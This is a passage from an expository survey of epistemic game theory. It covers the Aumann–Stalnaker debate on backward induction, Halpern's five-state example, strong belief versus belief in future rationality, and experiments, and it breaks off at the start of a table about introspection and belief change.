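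The proof starts at the end of the tree and works back. Suppose that common knowledge of rationality implies the backward-induction choice at every node after v. The player who moves at v has this common knowledge, so she knows what everyone will do after v. If her strategy prescribed anything but the backward-induction choice at v, she would know that switching to that choice would give her more, so she would not be rational. She therefore makes the backward-induction choice, and the same step applies to the node before. The theorem's assumptions can be satisfied, for example by a model with a single state in which everyone has the backward-induction strategy.

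Aumann avoids the paradox by evaluating B's plan before A moves. In the centipede game B knows, at the true state, that A stops at once and that her strategy includes taking the 4 at the last move. Aumann asks whether, given this knowledge, B could improve on his plan for the middle node. If B plans to stop there, he could not. He never has to consider what he would think if he saw A continue.

It is less clear what the players then know. They have common knowledge that play will not reach the middle node, and they also know what would happen "if" it did. Aumann called statements of this second kind *substantive conditionals*, and said they are neither material conditionals (which are true whenever the "if" part is false) nor counterfactuals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, de Bruin interpreted them as claims about a single choice of plans. On this reading, the theorem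 concerns what the players know before the game starts, and it leaves open whether B would keep to his plan after an unexpected move.

### Stalnaker's reply

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker thought this was the question to answer. In papers from 1996 and 1998, he argued that whether a player's choice is rational depends on both her beliefs and her policy for revising them. B's plan for the middle node applies only if A has continued. To judge that plan, we have to know what B would believe about A in that situation, which we may not be able to infer from his present beliefs.

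B may reasonably take a surprising first move by A as a sign that her last move will be surprising too, because a move can be evidence about a later one without causing it. B's prediction of her last move can therefore change, even though she will face the same choice between 4 and 3 however she got there.

Stalnaker (1998) argues in *Belief revision in games* that common knowledge of rationality does not justify either of two possible restrictions on how a player such as B revises beliefs. Under the first, epistemic independence, a surprise about one matter does not change opinions on certain others. Under the second, a principle of rationalization, players look for a rational explanation of a surprising move. Stalnaker accepts that both may be appropriate in some contexts, but neither follows from common knowledge of rationality, because that describes what the players are sure of now,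 while a revision policy describes what they would believe if they turned out to be wrong.

Stalnaker's theorem appeared to contradict Aumann's. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern heard both at a 1998 conference, during a round table on common knowledge of rationality and backward induction. Halpern (2003) describes the round table in the abstract of a talk on his 2001 paper of the same title, *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction*. The paper contains a single model in which both theorems are true.

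### Selection functions

Both men agreed, roughly, that a player is substantively rational if, for every node of hers, she would be rational if play were to reach it. Halpern locates the disagreement in the interpretation of this "if". He keeps Aumann's states and knowledge and adds a *selection function* f. For a state w and a node v, f(w, v) is the state that would obtain if play reached v, and it includes what the players would then know. Three conditions restrict the function:

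- *Success.* Play reaches v in the state f(w, v).
- *Centering.* If play already reaches v in w, then f(w, v) is w itself.
- *Minimality.* The players' strategies in f(w, v) are the same as in w from v onwards.

Under Stalnaker's definition, a player is substantively rational at state w if her choice at each of her nodes v is rational given what she knows at f(w, v). Aumann's definition instead uses what she knows at w.

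Success and centering resemble the earlier conditions on a revision rule. Minimality requires the players to do the same things from v onwards as they would have done in w, but it allows their beliefs about one another to change. B can therefore become unsure about A's last move even though A's plan for that move has not changed.

Halpern uses one selection function for all players, though his earlier work allowed each player to have her own. He says that one could reasonably add further conditions. For example, if a player thinks at w that play may reach v, one might require f(w, v) to be one of the states she considers possible. This would ensure that she narrows her beliefs in the ordinary way when she learns something consistent with them. His example also satisfies this condition, because it relies only on how players revise their beliefs after events they had considered impossible.

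### The five-state example

Halpern's game has the same tree as the centipede game but different payoffs, which Pacuit and Roy reproduce:

| How the game ends | A receives | B receives |
|---|---|---|
| A stops at once (O1) | 2 | 2 |
| B stops (O2) | 1 | 1 |
| A stops at the last move (O3) | 0 | 0 |
| Nobody stops (I3) | 3 | 3 |

The players have no conflict of interest. By backward induction, A continues at the last move, B at the middle one and A at the start, so each gets 3.

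The model has five states. A always knows which one she is in. B usually does too, but he cannot tell w2 from w3.

| State | A's strategy | B's strategy | What happens | States B considers possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | O1I3 | O2 | A stops at once | w1 |
| w2 | I1I3 | O2 | B stops | w2, w3 |
| w3 | I1O3 | O2 | B stops | w2, w3 |
| w4 | I1I3 | I2 | Nobody stops | w4 |
| w5 | I1O3 | I2 | A stops at the last move | w5 |

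Suppose the true state is w1. A stops at once, and each player gets 2. To see whether the players are rational in Stalnaker's sense, we have to check all three nodes.

Play reaches A's first move in every state, so centering keeps us at w1. A knows that if she continued, B would stop and she would get 1. Stopping gives her 2, so she is right to stop.

Play does not reach B's node in w1, so we need the selection function. It must select a state in which A continues (by success) and in which B plans to stop and A plans to continue at the last move (both by minimality), and only w2 fits. In w2, B also considers w3 possible, so he does not know what A would do at the last move. Continuing would give him 3 in w2 but 0 in w3, while stopping gives him 1 for certain. He does not know that continuing would be better, so his plan to stop is rational.

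For A's last move, the selection function has to select a state in which both players continue and A's plan for that move is still I3. The only such state is w4, where A gets 3 by continuing and 0 by stopping, so her plan is rational.

Both players are therefore rational at every node. At w1 each player considers only w1 possible, so their rationality is common knowledge (both know it, both know that they both know it, and so on). Yet A stops at once, B plans to stop too, and both players miss the payoff of 3 that backward induction would have given them.

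B's knowledge about A's last move explains the result. In w1 he knows that she would continue at that move, but he would no longer know this if she made her surprising first move. A stops because she knows this in advance. Her plan for the last move is the right one, but she can't benefit from it because B would not rely on it.

The model represents only what B considers possible, so judging whether his suspicion is reasonable requires adding probabilities. If p is his probability that A would stop at the last move, continuing is worth 3(1 − p) to him, and he prefers to stop only if p is greater than 2/3. That is a lot of suspicion, since stopping there would reduce A's own payoff, as well as B's, from 3 to 0. On the other hand, B was certain that A knew he would stop, so her first move looked to him like giving up 2 to get 1, and someone who does that could also make a mistake at the last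 move. B could instead have guessed that A wrongly expected him to continue, in which case he should continue. The three conditions on the selection function allow either response.

### Why both theorems are valid

Aumann would not call B rational at w1, because he would judge B's plan for the middle node by what B knows at w1. There B knows that A's strategy includes I3, so he knows that continuing yields 3 and stopping yields 1, which makes his plan the worse choice. The state w1 is therefore not a counterexample to Aumann's theorem, but it shows that the theorem's conclusion fails if one judges each choice by the beliefs the player would have when making it.

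The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the difference between Aumann's and Stalnaker's requirements as a change in the order of "there is" and "for every". Aumann requires that there is one state of knowledge relative to which the choices at all nodes are rational. Stalnaker requires that for every node there is a state of knowledge, possibly a different one each time, relative to which the choice at that node is rational.

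One more condition on the selection function, which Halpern calls F4, is enough to restore backward induction. Under F4, if a player at f(w, v) considers it possible that the others will play in a certain way from v onwards, she must already have considered that possible at w. A surprise may therefore remove possibilities about later play but may not add any. The example violates F4 because B considers only w1 possible at w1, which rules out O3, yet he considers O3 possible after the surprise.

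With F4, the backward-induction argument works again under Stalnaker's definition. In Halpern's game, common knowledge of rationality implies that A continues at the last move in every state the players consider possible. After a surprise, B cannot consider a different last move possible, so he knows that continuing gives him 3 and, being rational, he continues. A knows this and continues at the start. Halpern proves the result for all finite games of perfect information in which the payoffs differ at all the endpoints, and shows that every such game has a model that satisfies F4 and the other three conditions.

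In Aumann's theorem, the players' knowledge about later play does not change when one considers an unreached node. Halpern points out that F4 requires less than this, since it allows a player to become more certain. So the two theorems require the same kind of rationality but make different assumptions about belief revision. Aumann's players keep their expectations about later play after a deviation, while Stalnaker's may give them up. Adding levels of knowledge about rationality cannot settle which assumption is right, because rationality is already common knowledge at w1.

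### When would players keep their expectations?

Under F4, a surprised player treats the rest of the game as though it were a new game that begins at his node. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as acceptable after one deviation but less so when deviations are frequent or systematic. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* has a longer, six-move centipede game that illustrates the worry. The players again take turns, and the backward induction solution is again to stop at every move. By his second move, player 2 has seen player 1 continue twice. He gets 4 if he stops. If he continues, he gets 3 if player 1 stops next, and he can get 6 if she continues. It is therefore worth continuing if he thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that she will continue a third time, but backward induction requires him to be certain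 that she will stop.

The assumption may be more reasonable when players have independent reasons to think that deviations are accidents, as in Selten's theory of trembles. But whether they are accidents depends on the players or their circumstances, so an analyst would have to establish it separately for each application.

Thorsten Clausing worked out a version of the condition that explicitly refers to revised beliefs. In his framework, players can begin the game with a true common belief in its structure and in each other's rationality, and still fail to play by backward induction. To derive backward induction, he assumes *forward belief*, which means that at each node, the player who moves there believes, after any revision the node has required, that later players will choose rationally and will have similar beliefs about those who come after them. The condition doesn't concern earlier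 moves, so a deviation can't contradict it. B can think that A's first move was irrational, as long as he expects her to choose rationally from then on.

This avoids the paradox, since B no longer has to believe in common rationality at a node that common rationality rules out. Across a sufficiently large class of games, any condition stated only in terms of the players' knowledge and rationality that implies backward induction also implies forward knowledge of rationality, the counterpart of forward belief for players who know rather than merely believe. No weaker condition of this kind therefore implies backward induction in general, though one can accept backward induction for other reasons.

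Common knowledge of rationality can fail to produce backward induction even without surprises, because the players may not know how the others reason. In the centipede game, suppose A knows that B is rational and that B knows she is rational. She still has to know that he will infer that she would take the 4. If she isn't sure of this, she can't be sure that he will stop, and she may continue. Aumann's and Halpern's models cannot represent this doubt because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, standard models of games make it common knowledge that every player believes all the logical consequences of what she believes. These models therefore assume that the players know how one another reason, which is a requirement beyond common knowledge of rationality.

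### Describing only the actual course of play

Both sides assumed there is a fact about what B would do at a node he never reaches. Every state in their models includes a complete strategy for B, which specifies his choice even at such nodes. Some theorists have tried to do without such facts.

Samet introduced models in which a state describes only the moves that the players actually make, so a state in which A stops at once contains no move by B. Since A still needs to know what would follow if she continued, Samet adds a function that takes a player's present knowledge and a hypothesis and returns her *hypothetical knowledge*, which is what she would know if the hypothesis were true. Halpern had shown that selection functions can serve the same purpose. Samet's approach therefore removes the strategies from the states but keeps the belief revision. In 2013 Battigalli, Di Tillio and Samet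 developed a related approach in which strategies are part of the players' beliefs, including their beliefs about their own later choices, rather than further facts about the world.

Bonanno combines each state with a moment in time, so that a state gives the entire course of play and each moment gives the position reached so far. He judges a choice by the player's actual beliefs when she makes it, so B needs no policy for surprises that do not happen. If a surprise does happen, the description includes B's beliefs at that time, which need not derive from his earlier ones. Backward-induction play then follows if the first mover is rational and has correct beliefs, she believes the same of the next player, she believes that he believes the same of the one after, and so on.

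This way of describing a game is attractive because whether a choice was rational depends only on what was present when the player made it. It also avoids attributing to B a plan he may never have formed. But to compare stopping with continuing, A still needs a belief about what B will do if she continues. The chain of assumptions gives her that belief by restricting what she thinks B will believe when his turn comes. An assumption about how B responds to a surprise has therefore become one about how A expects him to respond. If she stops, nothing in the model could show that her expectation was wrong.

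Some predictions hold without any such assumption. Suppose only that each move the players actually make is rational given what they know at the time, that this is common knowledge, and that knowledge is never false. In the centipede game, nobody can then continue:

- If A continued at the last move, she would know that she was taking 3 instead of 4.
- If B continued, he would know that A was about to stop and that he was taking 1 instead of 2.
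- If A continued at the start, she would know that B was about to stop and that she was taking 0 instead of 1.

So A stops at once. Each step of the argument concerns a player who actually continues, so play does reach what follows, and the rules of the game fix the payoff from stopping instead. No player's rationality depends on a belief about a node that play does not reach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Bonanno (1991) and Aumann (1998) for the view that common knowledge of rationality may support the backward-induction path even where it does not support the full strategies. *Grappling With the Centipede* defends backward induction for the games this argument covers, those in which the backward-induction choice at every node ends the game.

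Halpern's game does not belong to that class. Its backward induction solution is for both players to continue. Stopping is a mistake only if continuing would have led to a better outcome, and that outcome is not part of the actual course of play. Common knowledge that all actual moves are rational is therefore consistent with A stopping at once for 2 and with both players continuing to the end for 3. Choosing between the two predictions requires an assumption about what B would believe if A surprised him.

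Even in the centipede game, the result depends on the players never being wrong. If they have beliefs instead of knowledge, A can continue because she expects her move to surprise B. She expects him to conclude that she would pass up the 4, and so to continue himself. She can believe this while also believing that B is rational and that he started out certain of her rationality. Common belief in rationality at the start of the game then rules out only the ending in which nobody stops.

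## Two ways of explaining a surprising move, 1996 to 2014

When A makes a move that B was certain she would not make, B can suppose that she made it deliberately or by mistake. A deliberate move is evidence about what she plans to do next, while a mistake is not. Between 1996 and 2014, game theorists turned these two reactions into exact rules of belief revision and worked out how players who follow each rule would act. The two rules lead to different predictions in some games. In a large class of games of perfect information, however, the predicted course of play is the same under both, even where a surprised player would react in opposite ways.

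### Strong belief: she meant it

In 1984 Pearce proposed a version of rationalizability for games played in stages, based on the informal idea that a surprised player credits her opponents with the most sophisticated reasoning that could have produced their moves. Pierpaolo Battigalli called this the *best rationalization principle* in 1996. *Strong Belief and Forward Induction Reasoning* (Battigalli and Siniscalchi, 2002) formalized it.

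Their central definition concerns any claim E about the other players. A player *strongly believes* E if

P(E given h) = 1 at every information set h that is compatible with E.

The player starts out certain of E and stays certain until an observation contradicts it. After that, the definition doesn't restrict her beliefs. Battigalli and Siniscalchi describe E as a "working hypothesis".

Strong belief follows fewer logical rules than certainty. Someone who is certain of "X and Y" is also certain of X, but a player can strongly believe "X and Y" without strongly believing X, because she may give up X after a move that contradicts the combination, even though X could still be true. It can also be impossible for her to strongly believe X and strongly believe Y, because a move can be compatible with each claim alone but not with both. A theory built on strong belief therefore has to specify which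 claims a player gives up first.

Battigalli and Siniscalchi do this with degrees of sophistication. A player has degree 0 if she is rational, meaning that her strategy is a best reply to her current beliefs at every information set it allows her to reach. She has degree 1 if she also strongly believes that the others are rational, and degree 2 if she also strongly believes that they have degree 1. Higher degrees are defined in the same way. A player of degree 2 starts out certain that her opponent has degree 1. If he makes a move that a player of degree 1 would not make, she believes only that he is rational, until he makes a move that a rational player would not make.

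The strategies compatible with every degree are the *strongly rationalizable* ones. For two players, this procedure finds them:

1. Start with all the strategies of both players.
2. Keep a strategy only if it is a best reply to some beliefs that obey the chain rule and that, at every information set, give probability 1 to the opponent's most durable strategies, meaning those that lead there and have survived the most rounds so far.
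3. Repeat until a round removes nothing.

### Belief in future rationality: no lesson from the past

Perea (2014), in *Belief in the opponentsʼ future rationality*, studies players who believe, at every stage, that their opponents will choose rationally in the future. In symbols, the requirement is

P(the others choose rationally from h onwards, given h) = 1 at every information set h.

Under strong belief, a player holds on to the same claim for as long as it is consistent with the moves she has seen. Here the claim changes as play proceeds, because it is always about future play. Past moves therefore cannot contradict it, as with Clausing's forward belief in the previous section, and a surprised player can explain the surprise however she likes.

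*Common belief in future rationality* adds the higher levels of belief. As Bonanno (2014) puts it, players are rational, always believe in their opponents' present and future rationality, believe that their opponents always believe in it too, and so on. In 2009, Baltag, Smets and Zvesper had used a related forward-looking condition, which they called dynamic rationality and expressed in a logic of changing beliefs.

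Perea's elimination procedure, *backward dominance*, uses strict dominance to remove strategies. Antonio Penta independently developed a similar procedure that tracks beliefs as well as strategies. *Beliefs, Plans, and Perceived Intentions in Dynamic Games* (Battigalli and De Vito, 2021) uses a version called *backwards rationalizability*, which differs from the procedure above only in what a player must believe at an information set h. She must give probability 1 to strategies of the opponent that lead to h and that, from h onwards, prescribe the same actions as some strategy that survived the previous round.

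Under strong rationalizability, B looks for a surviving strategy that explains how play got to h. Backwards rationalizability only requires a surviving strategy to match the opponent's play from h onwards, so the opponent may have reached h by a move that no surviving strategy contains. A reduced strategy is not enough here, because it omits the opponent's moves after such a slip, which B has to predict.

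### A game where the rules disagree

Player A can leave and take 2, in which case B also gets 2. If she enters, she and B simultaneously choose between two concerts, one of Chopin and one of Mozart. A prefers Chopin, B prefers Mozart, and both would rather go together than apart:

| After A enters | B chooses Chopin | B chooses Mozart |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses Chopin** | A 3, B 1 | A 0, B 0 |
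| **A chooses Mozart** | A 0, B 0 | A 1, B 3 |

A prefers to enter if she thinks B will choose Chopin with probability at least 2/3. B prefers Chopin only if he thinks A will choose it with probability at least 3/4. The game has two subgame perfect equilibria without randomization. In one, A enters and both choose Chopin. In the other, A leaves because both would choose Mozart if she entered.

Strong rationalizability settles the matter in three rounds:

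1. "Enter, then Mozart" gives A at most 1, and leaving gives her 2. The procedure removes it.
2. If A enters, "enter, then Chopin" is the only surviving strategy that explains her move. B must expect Chopin, so he chooses Chopin.
3. A expects this, and gets 3 by entering instead of 2 by leaving. She enters.

This is a forward induction argument. A has passed up a sure 2, which she would have no reason to do if she were going to settle for 1.

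Backwards rationalizability also removes "enter, then Mozart" in its first round, but it removes nothing after that. The plan "leave, and choose Mozart if I somehow find myself inside" survives. If A enters, B may suppose that she had this plan and entered by mistake, so he expects her to choose Mozart and does the same. He may equally expect her to choose Chopin. The procedure therefore allows B to choose either concert, and A either to leave or to enter and choose Chopin. A could enter and choose Chopin while B chooses Mozart, in which case both get nothing.

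In this game, belief in future rationality rules out no more than a much weaker assumption does. Under the weaker assumption, the players are rational and, at the start, are certain of each other's rationality, certain of each other's certainty, and so on, but they may believe anything after a surprise. Battigalli and De Vito note that this assumption also rules out only "enter, then Mozart".

Suppose B initially believes that A is rational and that she expects him to choose Mozart. Together these beliefs imply that she will leave. Her entry is compatible with either belief alone but not with both, so if she enters, he must give up at least one. Strong belief in rationality makes him give up the belief about what she expected of him, but the rules of the game give him no reason to prefer that explanation. In the equilibrium where A leaves, both players are rational and all the initial certainties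 about rationality hold, but B would respond to her entry by giving up his belief that she is rational.

The forward induction argument also requires the model to include a belief that would make entering rational for A. Battigalli and Siniscalchi construct a smaller model of the same game in which A can only believe that B will choose Mozart. A rational A then never enters. If she does enter, B cannot explain her move as rational, so strong belief in her rationality places no restriction on him, and she may rationally leave. To avoid building in such restrictions by accident, they prove their main theorems for models that contain every belief a player could have about the others, including beliefs about beliefs.

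Strong belief also helps justify the intuitive criterion. Battigalli and Siniscalchi derive the criterion by assuming the receiver strongly believes that the sender is rational and that she expects the equilibrium outcome if she follows the equilibrium. In the quiche equilibrium, only a strong sender could fit this hypothesis and still choose beer, so a receiver who sees beer concludes that the sender is strong, as the criterion requires.

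### Games of perfect information

Common knowledge of rationality did not settle the outcome of Halpern's game from the previous section, but both rules do. Each player gets 2 if A stops at once and 3 if nobody stops. B could stop if A surprised him by continuing, because he suspected that she might stop at the last move. Both rules exclude that suspicion. Under belief in future rationality, B expects A to prefer 3 to 0 at the last move. Under strong belief, he reasons that continuing and then stopping could never have earned her more than 1, so a rational A who gave up 2 must intend to continue again. Under either rule B continues, A foresees this, and each gets 3.

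In the three-move centipede game, the two rules again predict the same move at every point. If A's first move surprises B and he strongly believes in her rationality, he concludes that she hoped he would continue so that she could take the 4. He therefore stops, just as he would if he thought her move was a slip.

They come apart in a longer game due to Reny, which Battigalli and Siniscalchi analyse. A and B take turns, with two moves each:

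| How the game ends | A receives | B receives |
|---|---|---|
| A stops at once | 3 | 0 |
| B stops at his first move | 1 | 2 |
| A stops at her second move | 2 | 1 |
| B stops at his second move | 0 | 3 |
| Nobody stops | 4 | 0 |

Backward induction predicts that each player stops at every move. B stops at the last move because he prefers 3 to 0. A therefore stops at the move before, where she prefers 2 to 0. B stops at the move before that because he prefers 2 to 1, so A stops at the start and takes 3. Belief in future rationality gives the same prediction. If A surprises B by continuing, B still expects her to stop at her next move, so he stops first.

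Under strong belief, B explains A's move differently. If she planned to continue and then stop, she could get at most 2, less than the 3 she has just turned down. Continuing is rational only if she hopes to get 4 at the end, so she must think it at least two-thirds likely that B will never stop, even at the last move, where stopping gives him 3 instead of 0. B concludes that A is rational but thinks he will probably play irrationally. He expects her to continue again, so he continues too, planning to take the 3 at the end.

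B reacts in opposite ways in the two cases, but A stops at once in both because stopping gives her 3. If she continued, she would get 1 if B then stopped, and 0 or 2 if he continued too.

Both rules lead to the backward-induction path in every finite game of perfect information without relevant ties, the class of games that Aumann's theorem covers. Battigalli proved this for strong rationalizability in 1997, and Reny had earlier proved a related result. Both proofs used rather heavy mathematics, and Heifetz and Perea later found proofs that are easier to follow.

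One proof of this result uses a relation between the two procedures that Battigalli and De Vito derive from work by Chen and Micali. In any finite game where players observe all past moves, backwards rationalizability allows every course of play that strong rationalizability allows. In a game of perfect information without relevant ties, backwards rationalizability allows only the backward-induction path, because each player in turn has a single best choice given what will follow. Strong rationalizability never removes every strategy, so it must allow this path and no other.

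In the concert game, players move simultaneously, and the other procedure now allows several courses of play. Strong rationalizability allows only one of them.

In Reny's game, B can explain A's surprising move as rational only by assuming that she had a mistaken expectation. He then acts on that explanation, which leaves her worse off. If A knows how B would interpret the move, she does not have the mistaken expectation, so she has no reason to make the move. This informal argument does not replace a proof, because in the concert game A benefits from how B interprets her entry. There she chooses at the same time as B and can coordinate with him once he expects Chopin.

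The rules agree only when play goes as predicted. Suppose A continues in Reny's game and B has to decide what to do. If A slipped and will stop next time, but B thinks she meant it, he continues and gets 1 instead of 2. If she meant it and will continue again, but B thinks she slipped, he stops and gets 2 instead of 3. The difference between the rules therefore matters for predicting what follows an actual surprise, but not for predicting the first move.

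### Plans and slips

So far "she slipped" has been only an interpretation of belief in future rationality. Most models can't express it, because in them a strategy is both what a player intends to do and what she would in fact do. Battigalli and De Vito separate the two. A player's plan consists of her beliefs about her own behaviour, and her behaviour is a further fact that may not match. They then distinguish three conditions:

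- *Optimal planning.* The player works out her plan from the last moves to the first, choosing what is best at each point given her beliefs about the others.
- *Consistency.* She does what she planned.
- *Belief in continuation consistency.* At every point, she is certain that the others will follow their plans from then on, whether or not they have followed them so far.

A rational player satisfies the first two conditions. Suppose B was certain that A planned to leave and would leave. If she enters instead, he can keep believing that she does what she plans and conclude that he was wrong about her plan, as he does under strong belief. Or he can keep believing that she had that plan and conclude that she failed to carry it out this once. Under Battigalli and De Vito's third condition, he then expects her to carry out the rest of the plan, including the choice of Mozart.

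For games of perfect information without relevant ties, they prove that backward induction follows from two assumptions: all players plan optimally and believe in continuation consistency, and at every point in the game all are certain of this, certain that the others are certain, and so on. The players then have the backward-induction plans and expect the others to follow theirs, and if they are also consistent, they carry out their plans. The proof works backwards through the tree. At a last move, optimal planning is enough. Each earlier move requires one more level of belief about the others, so the number of levels needed at a node is the length of the longest remaining path. The first move of the three-move centipede game requires three levels.

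These conditions also avoid the paradox of the previous section. A move that departs from what B thought a player had planned can't show that she planned badly, because she may have failed to carry out a good plan. B can therefore remain certain at every node that she plans optimally, and give up the belief that she has been consistent up to now.

The drawback is that a player may, in Battigalli and De Vito's words, "stubbornly neglect the past". Halpern's condition F4 has the same weakness in long centipede games, where B must treat every further move by A as another isolated slip.

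They also prove that strong rationalizability follows from optimal planning and common strong belief in it, if the players are certain at every point that everyone carries out their plans, and certain that everyone is certain of this. That assumption was implicit in Battigalli and Siniscalchi's model, because the model did not separate plans from behaviour. Forward induction is therefore as demanding in its own way as backward induction. It requires players to find a purpose in every move whenever one is possible, even if the only candidate is as far-fetched as A's hope in Reny's game that B would turn down 3 for nothing.

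Neither result shows that a rational player has to use one rule or the other. Battigalli and Siniscalchi say they do not recommend strong rationalizability without qualification. They intend their theorem to let potential users judge whether its assumptions are plausible in a particular situation.

### Can one ranking describe each rule?

AGM theory describes how a person revises beliefs using a single ranking of possibilities. Strong rationalizability provides such a ranking of the opponent's strategies, because a strategy is more plausible the more rounds it survives. In the concert game, B ranks "enter, then Chopin" first, leaving second, and "enter, then Mozart" last. Whatever he observes, he believes that A is following one of the most plausible strategies consistent with it, which is what the procedure requires.

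Belief in future rationality cannot always be put in this form, as the concert game shows. Before A moves, the rule allows B to expect that she will leave, or that she will enter and choose Chopin, but not that she will enter and choose Mozart. A ranking that represents the rule would have to place the first two possibilities above the third, so once she has entered, it would leave only Chopin. But the rule then allows B to expect Mozart as well, because choosing Mozart can be rational from that point on. It allows this even though A's entering was compatible with his initial beliefs.

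B can follow the rule and still have a ranking, which might put leaving first, "enter, then Mozart" second and "enter, then Chopin" last. But the rule by itself also allows B to be certain at the start that A will enter and choose Chopin, and then, after she enters as he expected, to be certain that she will choose Mozart. No ranking produces this change of mind, and it violates the chain rule. A theory of belief in future rationality permits it unless the theory also requires updating. Perea proves that backward dominance selects exactly the strategies that players can rationally choose under common belief in future rationality when Bayesian updating is not required. Battigalli and De Vito require the chain rule, which rules out this change of mind.

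### Experiments with people

In the concert game, the two rules can lead B to choose different concerts after A has entered, so an experiment could test them against each other. Balkenborg and Nagel (2015), in *An Experiment on Forward versus Backward Induction*, had people play a game with an outside option where the two kinds of reasoning conflict. Their backward-induction prediction starts from an equilibrium of the part of the game after entry. This equilibrium is focal, meaning that it stands out to the players, and risk dominant, which roughly means that it is the safer choice for players who are unsure what the others will do. Harsanyi and Selten's (1988) theory of equilibrium selection gives the same solution, but forward induction rules it out.

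The choices agreed much better with Harsanyi and Selten's solution than with forward induction. This counts against strong belief as a description of how those people reasoned, but it is weaker evidence for belief in future rationality. Belief in future rationality alone does not determine which equilibrium players will expect after entry, so the successful prediction also relied on the assumption that they would expect the focal, risk-dominant one.

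Balkenborg and Nagel also consider other explanations. Players may care about fairness, in which case the payoffs on the experimenter's sheet are not their real payoffs, or they may reason through only a few levels of what the others think and so never complete the argument from the outside option. Balkenborg and Nagel find that theories in which players start from naive expectations and then learn could explain their own results, but not those of closely related experiments. Experiments that seem to favour forward induction call for similar caution, because a player may expect a bold choice from her opponent because she thinks he likes risk, without having concluded anything from what he gave up earlier.

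Experiments on the centipede game raise a more basic difficulty, because a move that is unexpected in theory may not surprise the people who see it. Wang (2015) asked players what they expected their opponents to do and what they thought their opponents expected. One group played an ordinary centipede game, in which both players can gain if they keep going, and another played a version in which the total payoff stays the same however long they continue. Players in the ordinary game less often made the choice that would earn them the most given their stated beliefs. They also less often believed that their opponents would maximise their own earnings, or that their opponents expected them to do so.

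Someone who doubts from the start that her opponent will maximise his earnings is not surprised when he continues. She only has to update her beliefs, so her behaviour is little evidence about either rule of belief revision. An experiment comparing the two rules therefore has to establish what the players believed before the move as well as what they did after it.

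## How much players must know about their own beliefs, 1989 to 2023

Strong belief and belief in future rationality describe what a player thinks about other players. Models of both usually assume that she knows her own beliefs. Economists began to relax this assumption in the late 1980s, first for what a player knows now and much later for what she would believe after a surprise. Players who are wrong about their present knowledge may accept bets that they would refuse in an ordinary equilibrium. But many of the usual predictions still hold for players who don't know what they would believe after a surprise, provided their beliefs obey the chain rule as play moves forward.

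### Not noticing that nothing happened

Aumann's model of backward induction divides the possible states of the world into groups, and a player always knows which group contains the true state. *Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus* (Geanakoplos 2021, first circulated in 1989) instead lists, for each state, the states that the player considers possible. These lists need not divide the states into separate groups.

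Suppose a decaying ozone layer would emit gamma rays. If the layer is decaying, scientists notice the rays, look for the cause and find it. If it is intact, there are no rays, but the scientists never thought to look for any, so they don't notice their absence and remain unsure whether the layer is decaying. They don't know that it is decaying, and they don't know that they don't know this, which is a failure of negative introspection. If they knew that they didn't know, they could work out that the layer is intact.

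This kind of mistake can cost a player money. In another of Geanakoplos's examples there are three states, and a bet pays 1 in state b and loses 1 in the other two. The player takes her information at face value:

| True state | Probability | States she considers possible | Her probability of b | What she expects from the bet | What she gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2/7 | a, b | 3/5 | 1/5 | −1 |
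| b | 3/7 | b | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| c | 2/7 | b, c | 3/5 | 1/5 | −1 |

She always bets and loses 1/7 on average. Someone with no information would refuse the bet, so she does worse despite knowing more. In state a, she fails to notice that she would have known if the state had been b. An uninformed opponent gains 1/7 on average by taking the other side, so it is an equilibrium for both of them to bet every time. Ordinary players who start from the same probabilities, as these two do, would never bet against each other in equilibrium merely because they had different information.

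Positive introspection can fail too. Suppose three states are equally likely, and a bet loses 2 in states a and b and wins 3 in state c. In state b the player considers b and c possible, and in the other two states she considers all three possible. She expects to gain 1/2 from the bet in state b and to lose 1/3 in the other states. She therefore bets only in state b, where she loses 2. In that state she knows that a is not the true state, but she doesn't know that she knows it, because she considers c possible, and in c she would not know it.

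Players can fail at introspection without making bad bets. Geanakoplos proves that players won't speculate against each other in equilibrium if each of them meets three conditions: she always considers the true state possible, she knows what she knows, and whenever two of her lists share a state, one contains the other. The ozone scientists meet all three conditions, but the bettor in the table fails the third because her lists for a and c overlap only in b. If a player violates any of the conditions, there are payoffs and opponents for which betting is an equilibrium.

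### Errors about information and differences in priors

The bettor can also be described as reasoning correctly from a wrong prior. After the message "a or b" she gives b a probability of 3/5, although in state b she would have received a different message. Someone who reasoned perfectly would also reach 3/5 if he had wrongly believed from the start that state b could produce any of the three messages.

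A correlated equilibrium extends Nash equilibrium by letting players base their actions on private signals, which may be related to one another. *Correlated Equilibrium with Generalized Information Structures* (Brandenburger, Dekel and Geanakoplos, 1992) showed that for every such equilibrium in which players misread their signals, there is one in which they reason correctly from different priors, with the same choices and the same expected payoffs. Conversely, players with a common prior can behave as if their priors differed, if they make certain errors. Some of these errors have to be so severe that a player rules out the true state.

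In matching pennies, one player's gain is the other's loss, so players with a common prior who make no errors in processing information both expect to get 0. Brandenburger and colleagues construct an equilibrium with such errors in which each player expects to win, whatever signal he receives. Someone makes this kind of error when he reads a newspaper article without asking how it would have read had the facts been different. Brandenburger and colleagues suggest that such players are best thought of as unaware of how they process information, since a player who knew this could correct his errors.

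These errors can change an equilibrium prediction, but they don't lead to anything that rationalizability rules out. In this model, a state matters only as evidence of what the others will do, and any payoff a player expects is one she could also expect under rationalizability. With more than two players, this requires a version of rationalizability that lets her treat her opponents' choices as correlated. Rationalizability doesn't require expectations to be correct, so it already allows for players with different priors.

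### Not knowing how one would react

A player can know exactly what she believes now but not know what she would believe after an event she thinks impossible. Battigalli, Catonini and Manili (2023), in *Belief change, rationality, and strategic reasoning in sequential games*, asked whether predictions depend on her knowing this. Theorists had been using several definitions of a coherent rule for revising beliefs, often a stricter one to justify a prediction than to compute it, and it was unclear whether it mattered which one they used.

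In the working paper behind the article, Battigalli, Catonini and Manili (2021) use a game between two players called Isa and Joe. Isa chooses L or R, and at the same time Joe chooses whether to quit or continue. If he quits, the game ends. If he continues, Isa sees this and can go across, which ends the game, or down. If she goes down, Joe sees that she did, but he does not see whether she began with L or R. He then chooses left or right. Both players receive the same payoff:

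| Isa's first move | Joe quits | Joe continues, Isa goes across | Isa goes down, Joe goes left | Isa goes down, Joe goes right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
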